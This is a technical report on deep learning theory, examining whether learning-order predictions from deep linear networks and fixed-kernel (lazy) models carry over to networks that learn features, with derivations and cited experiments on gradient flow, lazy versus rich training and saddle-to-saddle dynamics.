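# Whether learning-order predictions from lazy and linear regimes hold when neural networks learn features

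## What a learning-order prediction is and where the exact ones come from

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. Some parts of the target take much longer to fit than others. For example, an image classifier may learn to tell indoor from outdoor scenes early on but need many times as long to tell two breeds of dog apart. The learning time of a part is the training time at which the network's fit to it passes a stated threshold, and the learning order ranks the parts by learning time. A learning-order prediction gives this ranking in advance, from the data, the architecture and the initial weights.

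Theorists can derive the learning order exactly for a few simplified kinds of network. Most of these have no nonlinear functions between their layers, keep their internal features fixed during training, or start from very small weights. Networks used in practice are nonlinear and change their features during training, so it is uncertain how much of an exact prediction applies to them.

The uncertainty matters for predicting which goals a trained system will pursue. Training data may fit a proxy goal, which agrees with the intended goal on the training examples but can differ from it elsewhere. If a network learns the proxy first and the loss is then low, further training does little to push it toward the intended goal. Current theory is far from being able to predict which goals a network will learn. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026)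 places models' goals at the level of "psychology", the level farthest from the mathematics of training.

### Gradient flow, modes and kernels

Most of the exact results concern gradient flow. Practical training moves the weights in discrete steps, each roughly downhill on the loss L. Gradient flow is the limit of very small steps, in which the weights w follow the differential equation dw/dt = −∇L(w). This equation is usually impossible to solve because a network's output depends on its weights in a complicated way.

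Simon and colleagues describe two simplifications that make the equation of motion for training tractable. One is to remove the nonlinear functions between layers, which leaves a deep linear network, whose output is a product of weight matrices applied to the input. However many layers it has, the network can compute only linear functions of its input, but its training is still nonlinear because the matrices multiply one another. For suitable data and initial weights, the equation of motion separates into independent equations, one for each mode. A mode is an independent component of the target with its own learning speed. In a deep linear network, each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and the network learns the most strongly correlated pairs first.

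The other simplification keeps the nonlinear functions but replaces the network with its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights. Ordinary training changes a network's features, which are the functions of the input that it computes internally and uses for its output, such as the activity of a hidden unit. In the linearized network, the initial weights fix the features, and training changes only how much each one contributes.

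A model with fixed features is a kernel method. A kernel is a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, and it fully determines how a correction on one training example changes the output on every other input. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, identified the kernel that governs a neural network under gradient descent. For two inputs x and x′, it is the inner product of the gradients of the output with respect to the weights, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), so two inputs are similar if the same small change in the weights changes both outputs. In a network of ordinary size, this neural tangent kernel changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that, with their scaling of the weights, it converges to a specific kernel as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, and stays constant throughout training.

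Once the kernel is constant, the error under a squared loss again splits into modes, which are the kernel's eigenfunctions. The error along each mode shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to that mode's eigenvalue. For 512 images of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The top mode is almost a constant function, so in theory the network should correct its average output about 42 times faster than it fits the second mode. It should fit the second mode only about 1.4 times faster than the third.

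They also trained real networks, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units wide, on a target that lay along the second mode. Wider networks followed the predicted path more closely. The narrower ones converged faster than predicted, possibly because their kernel grew during training. Such growth doesn't change the learning order if it multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor, but it does make the predicted times wrong.

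### Lazy and rich training

Infinite width is not the only way to keep a network's features nearly fixed. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced the effect to the scale of the network's output. Suppose the output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor α. A small change in the weights is then enough to bring the output to its target. Over a fixed stretch of training, the weights move a distance of order 1/α, and the network follows nearly the same path as its linearization. In this lazy regime, the loss falls a long way while the internal features barely change. When α is small, the weights must move much further and the features change substantially to suit the task, which is called the rich regime, or feature learning.

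The same architecture can therefore train in either regime. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. With a multiplier of 0.1, the units' weights grow and cluster around the three directions the smaller network uses. The weights hardly move when the multiplier is 30, although the loss still drops.

A richness parameter scales the network's output to move training continuously between the lazy and rich regimes. A large α means lazy training, but some papers define a parameter that increases with richness, so the regime should be judged by how far the features change. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) shows why one parameter is enough for wide networks. A three-layer network has nine quantities to set, because each layer has an initial weight scale, a gradient scale and a size of change in its output.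 Six constraints come from requiring that the loss fall at a rate independent of width, that every layer's change help reduce the loss, and that no layer stay frozen. Fixing the initial size of the two hidden layers' activations removes two more degrees of freedom, which leaves only how much the hidden activations change. The transition from lazy to rich is smooth at ordinary widths but abrupt at infinite width. Rich training also requires the network's initial outputs to be small.

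Changing the size of the initial weights can have the same effect as changing the multiplier. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) completely solves a simple case, a linear predictor in which each coefficient is the difference of two squared weights. There are fewer training examples than inputs, so many predictors fit the data perfectly. Gradient flow from large initial weights ends at the kernel solution, the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which relies on many inputs. With very small initial weights, it ends at the rich solution, the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours a few inputs. If the true rule uses only r of d inputs, the rich solution needs on the order of r log d examples to generalize well, while the kernel solution needs on the order of d.

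In the model Woodworth and colleagues study, moderately large initial weights already give something close to kernel behaviour, but the guarantee for the rich limit requires exponentially small ones. They suggest that this is why experimenters have found the rich limit hard to reproduce. The asymmetry bears on much of the theory of learning order, because a theorem about vanishing initial weights may describe a condition that real training seldom approaches, even when the training is clearly rich.

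### Four claims that often run together

To say that a solvable model predicts how a network learns can mean any of four things:

- **Rank order.** The parts of the target pass their thresholds in the predicted sequence.
- **Size of the learning times.** Each part takes about as long as predicted, or at least the ratios between the times come out right.
- **Shape of the loss curve.** The loss shows stage-like learning, with long plateaus between sharp drops, where the model has it do so, and declines smoothly where the model has it decline smoothly.
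- **Features.** The network comes to compute the predicted functions of its input, and so learns the predicted parts at all.

Each can hold while the others fail, and this report judges the later evidence against them. With a fixed kernel, all modes begin to decay at once, each at its own rate, so they have a definite learning order but the curve has no plateaus. Changing the richness can change the size of the gaps between learning times without changing the order. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) reports that a mode's learning time is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue in the lazy regime and to the square root of its eigenvalue in the rich regime. Two modes whose eigenvalues differ by a factor of 100 would then be learned in the same order in both regimes, but their learning times would differ by a factor of 100 in the lazy regime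 and 10 in the rich one.

Exact learning times imply the learning order, but approximate ones do not. A factor-of-two error in the timing is enough to swap the second and third modes of the handwritten digits. A loss curve with clean steps is compatible with any order, because the total loss does not show which part the network has just learned.

*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) examines networks that judge whether two symbols are the same. In a rich network, the hidden weights line up as parallel or opposite vectors. A lazy network cannot form that structure because its hidden weights stay near their starting values, but with enough training examples it may still succeed by using statistical differences between "same" and "different" pairs. Correct answers are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the predicted features.

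*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) reports the most direct early test of rank order. The experiment replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with the signs of successive eigenfunctions of a network's initial tangent kernel. ResNet18, a common image network, needed more iterations to bring the training loss down to 0.01 when the eigenvalue was smaller, as kernel theory predicts. Accuracy on new images fell in the same order for networks and their linearizations, although the linearizations did much better on these labels. On another family of tasks, which involved separating two classes by a flat boundary in different directions, the convolutional networks did far better than their linearizations, but the tasks again ranked in the same order for both.

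This is good evidence that a kernel can rank targets by difficulty even when its performance predictions are badly wrong. The ranking is not quite a learning order, because the experiment used a separate training run for each target. When one network learns several parts together, the parts it learns early may change the features available for later ones, and comparing separate runs cannot detect that.

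### The case for solvable models and the case against

Simon and colleagues defend solvable models by analogy with physics. The hydrogen atom and the harmonic oscillator are much simpler than most physical systems, but their exact solutions give physicists intuition for systems they cannot solve. Deep linear networks have a similar use. They have no nonlinearity between layers, yet they still show sharp transitions, a strong dependence on the initial weights, and loss surfaces dominated by saddle points. They also learn some components of a task before others, much as nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. Any complete theory would also have to cover solvable cases like these.

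Deep linear networks have nonlinear training dynamics but can represent only linear functions of the data, while the tangent kernel can represent nonlinear functions but has linear training dynamics. Both learn strong modes before weak ones, so that result is harder to dismiss as an artefact of either simplification. Simon and colleagues can also point to a practical benefit, since the analysis of infinite width in the rich regime lets engineers tune a learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which means training a finished model further on a narrower task, happens close to the linearized regime.

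They acknowledge that linearized networks leave out feature learning and the difficulties of optimizing a real network, and that these models often overestimate how much data a network needs. No general framework yet covers networks that are nonlinear in both the data and the weights.

Critics think this concession gives up the main point. The clearest numbers come from Chizat and colleagues, who wrote years before this defence. They trained widened versions of two image networks on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with an output multiplier of ten million, which makes the training lazy. Lazy training lowered accuracy on new images from 89.7% to 61.7% for VGG-11 and from 91.0% to 56.7% for a ResNet. A method with random, untrained features had reached 84.2%. They concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of networks on hard, high-dimensional tasks.

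Accuracy on the training images is more informative about learning order. The normal networks fitted more than 99% of those images, and the lazy ones 61% and 55%. Chizat and colleagues attribute the lazy networks' poor fit to a badly conditioned linearized model, whose eigenvalues are so unequal that its slowest modes take extremely long to learn. If applied to the normal networks, that model would predict that much of the target was still unlearned when training ended, but those networks had learned it. Its predicted learning times are therefore far too long. The predicted order might still be right, but it can't be checked from final accuracies.

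How much the features matter depends on the target. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with their own tangent kernels. On staircase functions, targets in which each higher-order term adds one new variable to a term already present, the networks' error was orders of magnitude lower than the kernels' once they had about a thousand examples. The same happened on targets that depend on only a few directions in the input. On CIFAR-10, the kernel's error was similar to the network's up to about ten thousand examples. A deep linear network is even more limited than the kernel on a staircase, because it cannot represent a product of variables and so cannot predict when one will be learned.

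Even so, how much a network's features change is a poor measure of how useful they become. When Göring and colleagues rescaled the output of a network on the staircase task, measured feature change no longer distinguished training on true labels from training on shuffled ones, yet the error on new data stayed largely the same. Feature learning may well be central to the superior performance of neural networks, as Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) hold in *Lecture notes*. But a measurement of how rich the training was does not by itself show whether a predicted order should have failed.

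Uniform growth of the kernel preserves the order in which modes are learned, but rotation can change it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the tangent kernel of a real network also rotates during training, mostly along a single axis, and that this rotation lets the network fit its training labels quickly. A mode that was weak at the start can then become strong, so a ranking computed from the initial kernel stays correct only if the rotation favours the modes that were already strong.

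## Exact learning orders in linear networks and kernels

Deep linear networks and fixed kernels both fit strong modes before weak ones, but strength means something different in each. In a linear network, a mode's strength is the correlation between a pattern in the inputs and a pattern in the outputs. In a kernel, it depends on how much the inputs vary along the mode, not on the target. The two definitions often rank modes the same way, but when they don't, the theories predict different learning orders for the same data.

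### The two-layer linear network

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solved the basic case, a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. The network computes W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. Under a squared loss, its training depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations among the inputs and the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. A singular value decomposition of the input-output matrix gives the modes and the correlation strength s of each.

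For one mode, let a be the weight from the input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the weight from the hidden layer to the output pattern. The network's response along the mode is the product q = ab. If the input pattern has variance g, the error vanishes when q reaches w = s/g, which is the weight that ordinary linear regression would assign. Gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(s − g ab), db/dt = a(s − g ab).

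The bracket is the error that remains. Each layer learns at a speed proportional to the other layer's weight, because the first layer affects the output only through the second, and the second has only the first layer's signal to work with. By the product rule, dq/dt = (a² + b²)(s − g q). If a = b, then a² + b² = 2q, and a change in the unit of time absorbs the factor of 2:

dq/dt = q(s − g q).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards the limit of its food supply. The response first grows exponentially at rate s, then levels off as it approaches w. From a starting value q₀, it reaches half of w at time

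t = (1/s) ln(w/q₀ − 1).

The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is roughly inversely proportional to s. If q₀ is a millionth of w, the mode takes about 11.6/s to reach a tenth of its final strength, and only another 4.4/s to reach nine tenths. When several modes have well-separated strengths, the loss therefore falls in stages separated by plateaus, and during each plateau the weights stay near a saddle point.

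The derivation rests on five assumptions:

- **Gradient flow on a squared loss over the whole dataset.** Noise from small batches, or an optimizer such as Muon, changes the equation.
- **Aligned inputs.** The input patterns of the modes must be the principal axes of the data, the uncorrelated directions along which the inputs vary. Saxe and colleagues mainly treat white inputs, which have the same variance in every direction, and extend the equations to unequal variances in an appendix.
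- **Decoupled weights.** Each mode must start with its own direction in the hidden layer. Otherwise the modes compete for hidden units. The hidden layer also needs at least as many units as there are modes, or the network ends up with only the strongest ones.
- **Balanced layers.** The weights a and b must start equal. Gradient flow conserves a² − b², so they then stay equal.
- **A small positive start.** If a and b are both exactly zero, neither ever moves.

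Small random weights break the decoupling assumption, but Saxe and colleagues found that the formula still approximates the learning curves of linear networks well. In their simulations, competition between modes delayed learning somewhat. A network with a tanh nonlinearity behaved similarly on the same task, though they warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

Misaligned inputs disrupt the learning order more. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) studies inputs with one high-variance direction (the spike) and a target that lies partly along it. In one simulation, the variance along the spike was 21 times that in other directions, and the cosine of the angle between spike and target was 0.3. The network started from tiny weights. After a plateau, the loss dropped sharply as the weights grew along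 the input-output correlation, which pointed almost entirely along the spike (a cosine of 0.99). The weights then turned towards the true target, and the loss declined smoothly. The network thus first learned a distorted version of the whole target, then corrected it. No closed-form solution is known for general unequal variances, even in linear networks.

### What depth changes

With L weight matrices in a chain, all starting at the same strength, the equation for a mode becomes

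dq/dt = L q^(2 − 2/L) (s − g q).

A single matrix (L = 1) gives dq/dt = s − g q, so the mode approaches w exponentially at a rate set by its variance, and the correlation no longer affects the speed. Two matrices give the logistic equation in the original unit of time. With three or more matrices, the relative growth rate is very low at first and rises as q grows, so the delay is longer and the rise more abrupt. When q₀ is small, the learning time is close to q₀^(−(1 − 2/L)) / ((L − 2)s), which depends on a power of q₀ instead of its logarithm, as with two matrices.

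The learning time is still inversely proportional to s, so extra depth lengthens the plateaus without changing which modes are learned sooner. It also brings the ratios between learning times closer to the ratios between correlations, because the final strength w affects the delay less.

Saxe and colleagues also show that very deep linear networks need not be slow to train. They trained networks with 3 to 100 layers, counting the input and output, on handwritten digits, using the best learning rate for each depth. The number of training steps needed levelled off as depth increased. Their theory predicts that very deep networks learn with only a finite delay relative to a shallow network, and that this delay is longer when the initial mode strength is smaller.

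### Exponential decay in a fixed kernel

In the lazy regime the kernel stays constant. The output on any input x then changes according to the errors on the training examples, each weighted by its similarity to x:

df(x)/dt = Σ K(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)).

Collect the training errors in a vector r, and the similarities between training examples in a matrix K. The equation becomes dr/dt = −K r. Along an eigenvector of K, multiplying by the matrix is the same as multiplying by its eigenvalue λᵢ, so

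rᵢ(t) = rᵢ(0) e^(−λᵢt).

The error on mode i halves after a time ln 2/λᵢ, regardless of the mode's size in the target. If the mode is ten times larger, its error is ten times larger but also shrinks ten times faster. The mode's size affects the learning time only when the threshold is an absolute error ε rather than a fraction of the mode, in which case the learning time is (1/λᵢ) ln(|rᵢ(0)|/ε).

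*Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations* (Nakamuta and Teramae, 2026) shows that the difference from the logistic equation comes from feedback between the layers. When both layers of a wide two-layer linear network train, growth in one speeds up growth in the other, which makes the learning speed depend on the target. Freezing either layer removes this feedback. If the output layer is frozen and only the first layer trains, each mode's error decays exponentially, at a rate proportional to the variance of its input and independent of the target.

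Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, computed how the first gradient step changes a network's initial kernel in the limit of infinite width. The step adds a single new feature to the kernel of every hidden layer. If the target is linear and noise-free and there are many examples, this feature scales each principal axis of the inputs by s, its variance times its weight. The ranking by correlation therefore starts to enter the kernel at the first step. The size of the addition in layer ℓ is proportional to ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6, so it is 14 times as large in the third hidden layer as in the first.

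### Kernel eigenvalues from the input variances

Predicting a learning order from a kernel requires its eigenvalues, which usually means building and diagonalizing a matrix with a row for every training example. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* gives a formula that avoids this for rotation-invariant kernels, which depend only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them. These kernels include the tangent kernels of infinitely wide fully connected networks.

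The formula starts from the principal axes of the data, with variances g₁, g₂ and so on. Each eigenfunction is approximately a product of Hermite polynomials, one for each axis. In a coordinate z rescaled to variance 1, the first three Hermite polynomials are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. If an eigenfunction has degree k₁ along the first axis, k₂ along the second and so on, its eigenvalue is

λ = c(k) · g₁^k₁ · g₂^k₂ · …, where k = k₁ + k₂ + …

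The level coefficient c(k) depends only on the kernel. For inputs of typical length, the kernel is a power series in their dot product, and c(k) is k! times the coefficient of the k-th power.

A Gaussian kernel in one dimension shows why the formula works. It is equivalent to a list of features proportional to 1, x/σ, x²/σ² and so on, where σ is the kernel's width. If σ is much larger than the spread of the data, each feature is typically much larger than the next, so the constant is the top eigenfunction and x comes second. The feature x² overlaps with the constant, and subtracting the overlap leaves the second Hermite polynomial. Repeating this at each degree k gives the remaining Hermite polynomials, with eigenvalues proportional to (g/σ²)^k.

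The formula ranks functions by eigenvalue, which isn't always the same as ranking them by degree. Suppose two input directions have variances 1 and 0.001, and σ² = 10. Up to a common factor, the linear function of the first direction has eigenvalue 0.1, the quadratic 0.01 and the cubic 0.001, while the linear function of the second direction has eigenvalue 0.0001. The kernel method therefore fits a cubic in the high-variance direction before a linear function of the low-variance one. Any simplicity bias it has is a preference for large eigenvalues, which depend on the variance of the input direction as well as the degree of the function.

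The approximation has three conditions, one of which is that the level coefficients decay fast enough for each degree to dominate the next. This means c(k) must be much larger than c(k + 1) times the largest input variance. Narrowing a Gaussian kernel on a fixed dataset eventually makes the approximation fail.

The data must also have many effective dimensions, so that inputs have nearly equal lengths and the kernel behaves like a function of the dot product alone. Effective dimension is the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares. For the tangent kernel of a network with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, agreement worsens as effective dimension falls. Gaussian kernels are smooth enough that the condition is unnecessary.

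Finally, the data must be close to Gaussian. The formula is provably exact for Gaussian data in two limits, a very wide Gaussian kernel and a dot-product kernel whose coefficients decay very fast. On real data it is an empirical approximation, and it is more accurate for complex data than for simple data. Agreement was good on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, and progressively worse on house numbers, handwritten digits and tables of measurements.

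None of these conditions involves the target, so for a given kernel, the input variances determine the whole learning order. Experiments are needed to test whether nonlinear networks that learn features follow the same order.

### Two features, two orders

In this example, the target is the sum of two linear features of the input. Feature A has variance 4 and weight 0.5, and feature B has variance 1 and weight 3. Their correlations with the output are s = 2 for A and s = 3 for B. For the linear network, the two-layer formula gives the time at which each response reaches half its final strength. The kernel is the dot product of the inputs, and its eigenvalues are the input variances.

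| | Feature A | Feature B | Learned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input variance g | 4 | 1 | |
| Weight w | 0.5 | 3 | |
| Correlation s = g w | 2 | 3 | |
| Half-learning time, kernel | 0.17 | 0.69 | A |
| Half-learning time, linear network, q₀ = 0.001 | 3.11 | 2.67 | B |
| Half-learning time, linear network, q₀ = 0.05 | 1.10 | 1.36 | A |

The kernel and the linear network use different units of time, so times can only be compared within a row. The kernel method learns A four times as fast as B, although A accounts for only a tenth of the output variance. The linear network initialized with small weights learns B first, because B's larger weight more than makes up for its smaller input variance.

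The last row shows that the order in the linear network depends on its initial weights. A has a smaller final strength than B, so the same starting value is a larger fraction of A's final strength. When q₀ is above about 0.013, this difference is enough for A to be learned first. The order also depends on what fraction of final strength counts as learned. With q₀ = 0.001, A reaches 5% of its final strength slightly before B does (1.63 against 1.69), but B then overtakes it. A third weight matrix widens B's lead, raising the ratio of A's half-learning time to B's from 1.16 to 1.42.

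This conflict arises only when variance and weight rank the features in opposite orders. For very small q₀, B is learned first if the ratio of its weight to A's is larger than the ratio of A's variance to B's. Here, B's weight is 6 times A's, and A's variance is 4 times B's. Many natural set-ups have no such conflict. If every part of the target contributes equally to the variance of the output, then w is proportional to 1/√g and s to √g. Both theories then predict that high-variance features are learned first, with learning times that grow as 1/g in the kernel and roughly as 1/√g in the linear network. At least for linear features, this explains the reported change from an inverse to an inverse-square-root law between the lazy and rich regimes. It also means that experiments with equally sized targets cannot distinguish the two rankings.

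There is therefore no single "exact" order to test a real network against. Learning B before A is inconsistent with the kernel prediction but consistent with the small-weight linear theory, while learning A first could be consistent with either, depending on the initial weights. A usable prediction has to include the theory behind it, the size of the initial weights and the threshold for counting something as learned.

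### Solutions that connect the lazy and rich orders

The equation dq/dt = (a² + b²)(s − g q) covers both orders if the layers may be unequal. Let δ = b² − a² be the imbalance between the output layer and the first layer. Gradient flow conserves it, and since (a² + b²)² = δ² + 4q²,

dq/dt = √(δ² + 4q²) (s − g q).

When δ is zero, this is the logistic equation. When δ is much larger than 2q throughout training, the square root stays close to |δ|, and the equation becomes dq/dt = |δ| g (w − q). The error then decays exponentially at a rate proportional to the input variance, as in a kernel method. One layer's weight is so large that it barely changes proportionally, and it acts as a fixed set of features while the smaller layer learns.

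Suppose A and B both start at q = 0 with the same imbalance. With an imbalance of 1, A is half learned at time 0.33 and B at 0.78, in the time unit the table uses for the linear network. With an imbalance of 0.01, B is half learned first, at 2.36, and A at 2.64. The order switches at an imbalance of about 0.05.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the corresponding problem for whole weight matrices. They assume that the difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ starts as a multiple δ of the identity matrix, which gives every mode the same imbalance. They also assume white inputs and a hidden layer as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. When the starting weights are also aligned with the task, each mode's learning curve becomes logistic as δ approaches zero. As |δ| grows without limit, every mode approaches its target exponentially at the same rate, |δ|.

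The lazy limit therefore has no learning order in this setting, because white inputs make all the kernel's eigenvalues equal and all modes are learned at the same rate. From a small initialization, moving from the rich to the lazy regime shrinks the lead of the strongly correlated modes to zero but never reverses it. The reversal between A and B requires unequal input variances, which the solution of Dominé and colleagues excludes.

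The solution of Nakamuta and Teramae allows unequal variances, provided that the inputs and the target are aligned and the network is infinitely wide. If S is the sum of the initial weight variances in the two layers and γ is the richness parameter, each mode closes the last of its error at the rate

g √(S² + 4γ²w²) / γ².

When γ is small, this is close to gS/γ² and depends only on the input variance. When γ is large, it is close to 2gw/γ, which is proportional to s. In the cases they study, variance and target weight both fall from one mode to the next, so the modes are learned in the same order in both regimes.

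The order of A and B does change, but at a much larger γ than the formula for the final rate suggests. Their final rates are equal when γ is 0.87 times S, but A still reaches half its strength first for γ up to about 20 times S. Every mode starts out small and therefore lazy, even in a network that later becomes rich, and this early period favours A.

Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, proved that ordinary random weights produce the same mixture of regimes. In a wide network, a mode starts out behaving as if its layers were unbalanced, even when both layers have the same initial variance. This happens because the mode's incoming and outgoing weights form two large vectors that are nearly perpendicular, so their product starts near zero. A singular value of W₂W₁ follows lazy dynamics while it is below the initial variance of a weight multiplied by the width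 of the hidden layer, and balanced dynamics once it is well above that threshold.

One network can therefore be lazy along some modes and rich along others at the same time. Tu and colleagues trained a linear network to recover a matrix of rank 5 from a noisy copy. All singular values began below the threshold, and the network aligned with the task during this lazy period. The five largest then crossed the threshold, sped up and converged while those that fitted only noise were still small. The error on the true matrix was lowest during that interval. If the initial weights are so large that no singular value ever crosses the threshold, the network fits signal and noise at the same proportional rate, so there is no such interval.

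The direction of the imbalance also matters when the input and output layers differ in size. Dominé and colleagues found that a network that narrows from input to output is lazy when its output weights are much larger than its input weights. When the input weights are much larger, training starts lazily, but the network cannot reach the solution with its initial features, so they begin to change after a delay. In networks that widen towards the output, these two cases are swapped. A kernel computed at the start can therefore describe early training correctly but become inaccurate once the features change.

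In all these linear networks, strong imbalance either makes training lazy or delays the change in features. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) show in *Get rich quick* that this does not hold in nonlinear networks. They trained wide ReLU networks to imitate a much smaller network, keeping the overall scale of the weights small and varying the balance between layers. When the output weights were larger than the first-layer weights, the first layer learned faster and the hidden units aligned closely with those of the smaller network. With the opposite imbalance, the hidden units stayed unaligned. An imbalance that makes a linear network follow the kernel's order can therefore speed up feature learning in a nonlinear one.

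## Theory of nonlinear networks that learn one unit at a time

A linear network learns in stages because each mode grows faster as it gets larger, so from small initial weights the strongest mode grows well before the others. Many nonlinear networks also learn in stages from small initial weights, though they don't have modes of this kind. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) offers one explanation for fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. Training starts near a point where the network behaves as if it had no units, and each stage adds one or a few.

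The units are the interchangeable parts of a layer. In a fully connected layer they are hidden neurons. In a convolutional layer they are kernels, small filters that the layer applies at every position of an image. In an attention layer they are heads, which combine information from different positions in a sequence. The layer adds up the contributions of its H units:

f(x) = φ(x; u₁)v₁ + … + φ(x; u_H)v_H.

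Here uᵢ stands for a unit's input weights, vᵢ for its output weights, and φ for its response. Zhang and colleagues call a function simple if the architecture can express it with few units. Simple functions have low rank in a linear network and few kinks (places where the slope changes) in a ReLU network.

### Small networks inside large ones

Gradient flow stops where the gradient is zero. Such a fixed point is a saddle if the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Zhang and colleagues prove that every fixed point of a narrow network reappears in wider networks of the same architecture.

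Suppose a one-unit network has reached the best fit that one unit allows, so its gradients are zero. A two-unit network computes the same function if both units have the original input weights and the original output weight is split between them, say 30% and 70%. Each output weight then has the same gradient as the original, and the gradients for the two sets of input weights are 0.3 and 0.7 times the original, so they are all zero too. Keeping the first unit unchanged and giving the second zero weights also gives zero gradients, if a unit with zero weights outputs zero. When two units could fit the data better than one, such a point is typically a saddle.

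The second result concerns the paths between these saddles. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A unit with zero weights stays at zero if its response is zero there. Two ReLU units with proportional weights stay proportional, because doubling a ReLU unit's input weights doubles its response. Each relation defines an invariant manifold, a set of weights that gradient flow never leaves once it is there. On the manifold, a wide network can compute only what a narrower one can, and each extra relation lowers its effective width by one.

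Suppose the weights are at a saddle with effective width h. A small push that breaks exactly one relation puts them on a manifold with effective width h + 1. They then move along this manifold until they reach a fixed point of a network with h + 1 units. If h + 1 units cannot fit the data, this point is generally another saddle, and the loss plateaus again.

Both results also hold for deep networks, but they show only that such paths exist. Random initial weights satisfy none of the relations exactly, so training follows such a path only if the early dynamics bring the weights close to a manifold. Zhang and colleagues identify two mechanisms that do this.

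### Time scales that separate by direction

The first mechanism applies when a unit's response is linear in its own weights, as in linear fully connected and convolutional networks. Near zero, the network's output is negligible, and the weights approximately follow

dvᵢ/dt = Σuᵢ, duᵢ/dt = Σᵀvᵢ,

where Σ is the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. The weights of every unit grow along the kth singular direction of Σ at the rate sₖ, its correlation strength. By the time the weights along the strongest direction have grown from size ε to order one, those along the second are still of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). If ε is a millionth and the second direction is half as strong as the first, this is about 0.001. If the second is 90% as strong, it is about 0.25, and the separation is poor.

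At the end of the first plateau, all units therefore point in nearly the same direction, and the network is close to a manifold with effective width one. This closes part of a gap in the theory of Saxe and colleagues, which assumed that the weights start out aligned, because here the alignment emerges from random weights. The data determine the learning order through the gaps between the correlation strengths, but only if the optimizer preserves those gaps. The Muon optimizer does not, because it makes all singular values of an update roughly equal.

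ReLU units are piecewise linear, so Zhang and colleagues conjecture that they follow the same mechanism. They trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, starting from weights of about one millionth. In both kinds of network, the loss plateaued partway through training, and the plateau lasted longer for pairs that are harder to tell apart. The correlation strength that governs this plateau in the linear network is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 but 1.38 for 3 and 5, so the network should take about 2.8 times as long to leave the plateau when trained on 3 and 5. Zhang and colleagues report that the strengths approximately matched the durations. Each time the loss dropped, one more singular value in the first layer also grew.

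### Time scales that separate by unit

The second mechanism applies when a unit's response is quadratic in its weights. One example is linear self-attention, which is attention without the softmax, the function that turns similarity scores into attention weights that add up to one. Each head multiplies its key weights by its query weights, so its response is quadratic in the two together.

The simplest equation with this kind of growth is dv/dt = v², whose solution is

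v(t) = 1 / (1/v(0) − t).

Suppose two units grow according to dv/dt = v², starting at 0.010 and 0.008. When the first reaches 1, at t = 99, the second is at 1/(125 − 99), or about 0.038. The ratio between them has grown from 1.25 to 26. Under exponential growth, dv/dt = v, it would have stayed at 1.25.

If both starting values are ten times smaller, the gap widens, and the first unit is 251 times as large as the second by the time the first reaches 1. The gap is narrower when the starting values are closer together. For example, a unit that starts at 0.0099 has reached 0.50 when one that starts at 0.010 reaches 1.

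In a quadratic network, one unit therefore grows large while the rest stay near zero, which again puts the network close to a manifold with effective width one. The initial weights determine which unit grows first and how long the others lag behind. Zhang and colleagues derive this for a network with a single output and conjecture that this separation between units is at least as strong for responses of higher degree.

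After training, each feature is spread over many units if time scales separated by direction, but concentrated in one or a few units if they separated by unit. Concentrated features make the network easier to prune.

They also lead to different predictions about what lengthens or shortens the plateaus:

| Change | Response linear in the unit's weights | Response quadratic in the unit's weights |
|---|---|---|
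| More units | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| More equal strengths in the data | Shorter plateaus; only the initial one remains if all are equal | Shorter plateaus, which remain even if all are equal |
| Larger random initial weights | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |

The effect of width follows from the v² example. Drawing more units from the same distribution leaves smaller gaps between the largest starting values, so the next unit grows soon after the first. In a linear network, all units grow together along the same direction, so adding more units makes little difference.

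Zhang and colleagues tested the predictions on targets with three components whose strengths followed a power law. Adding heads to linear self-attention shortened its plateaus, while adding units to a linear network hardly changed its loss curve. When the strengths were equal, the linear network learned all three components in one drop in loss, but linear self-attention still learned in stages.

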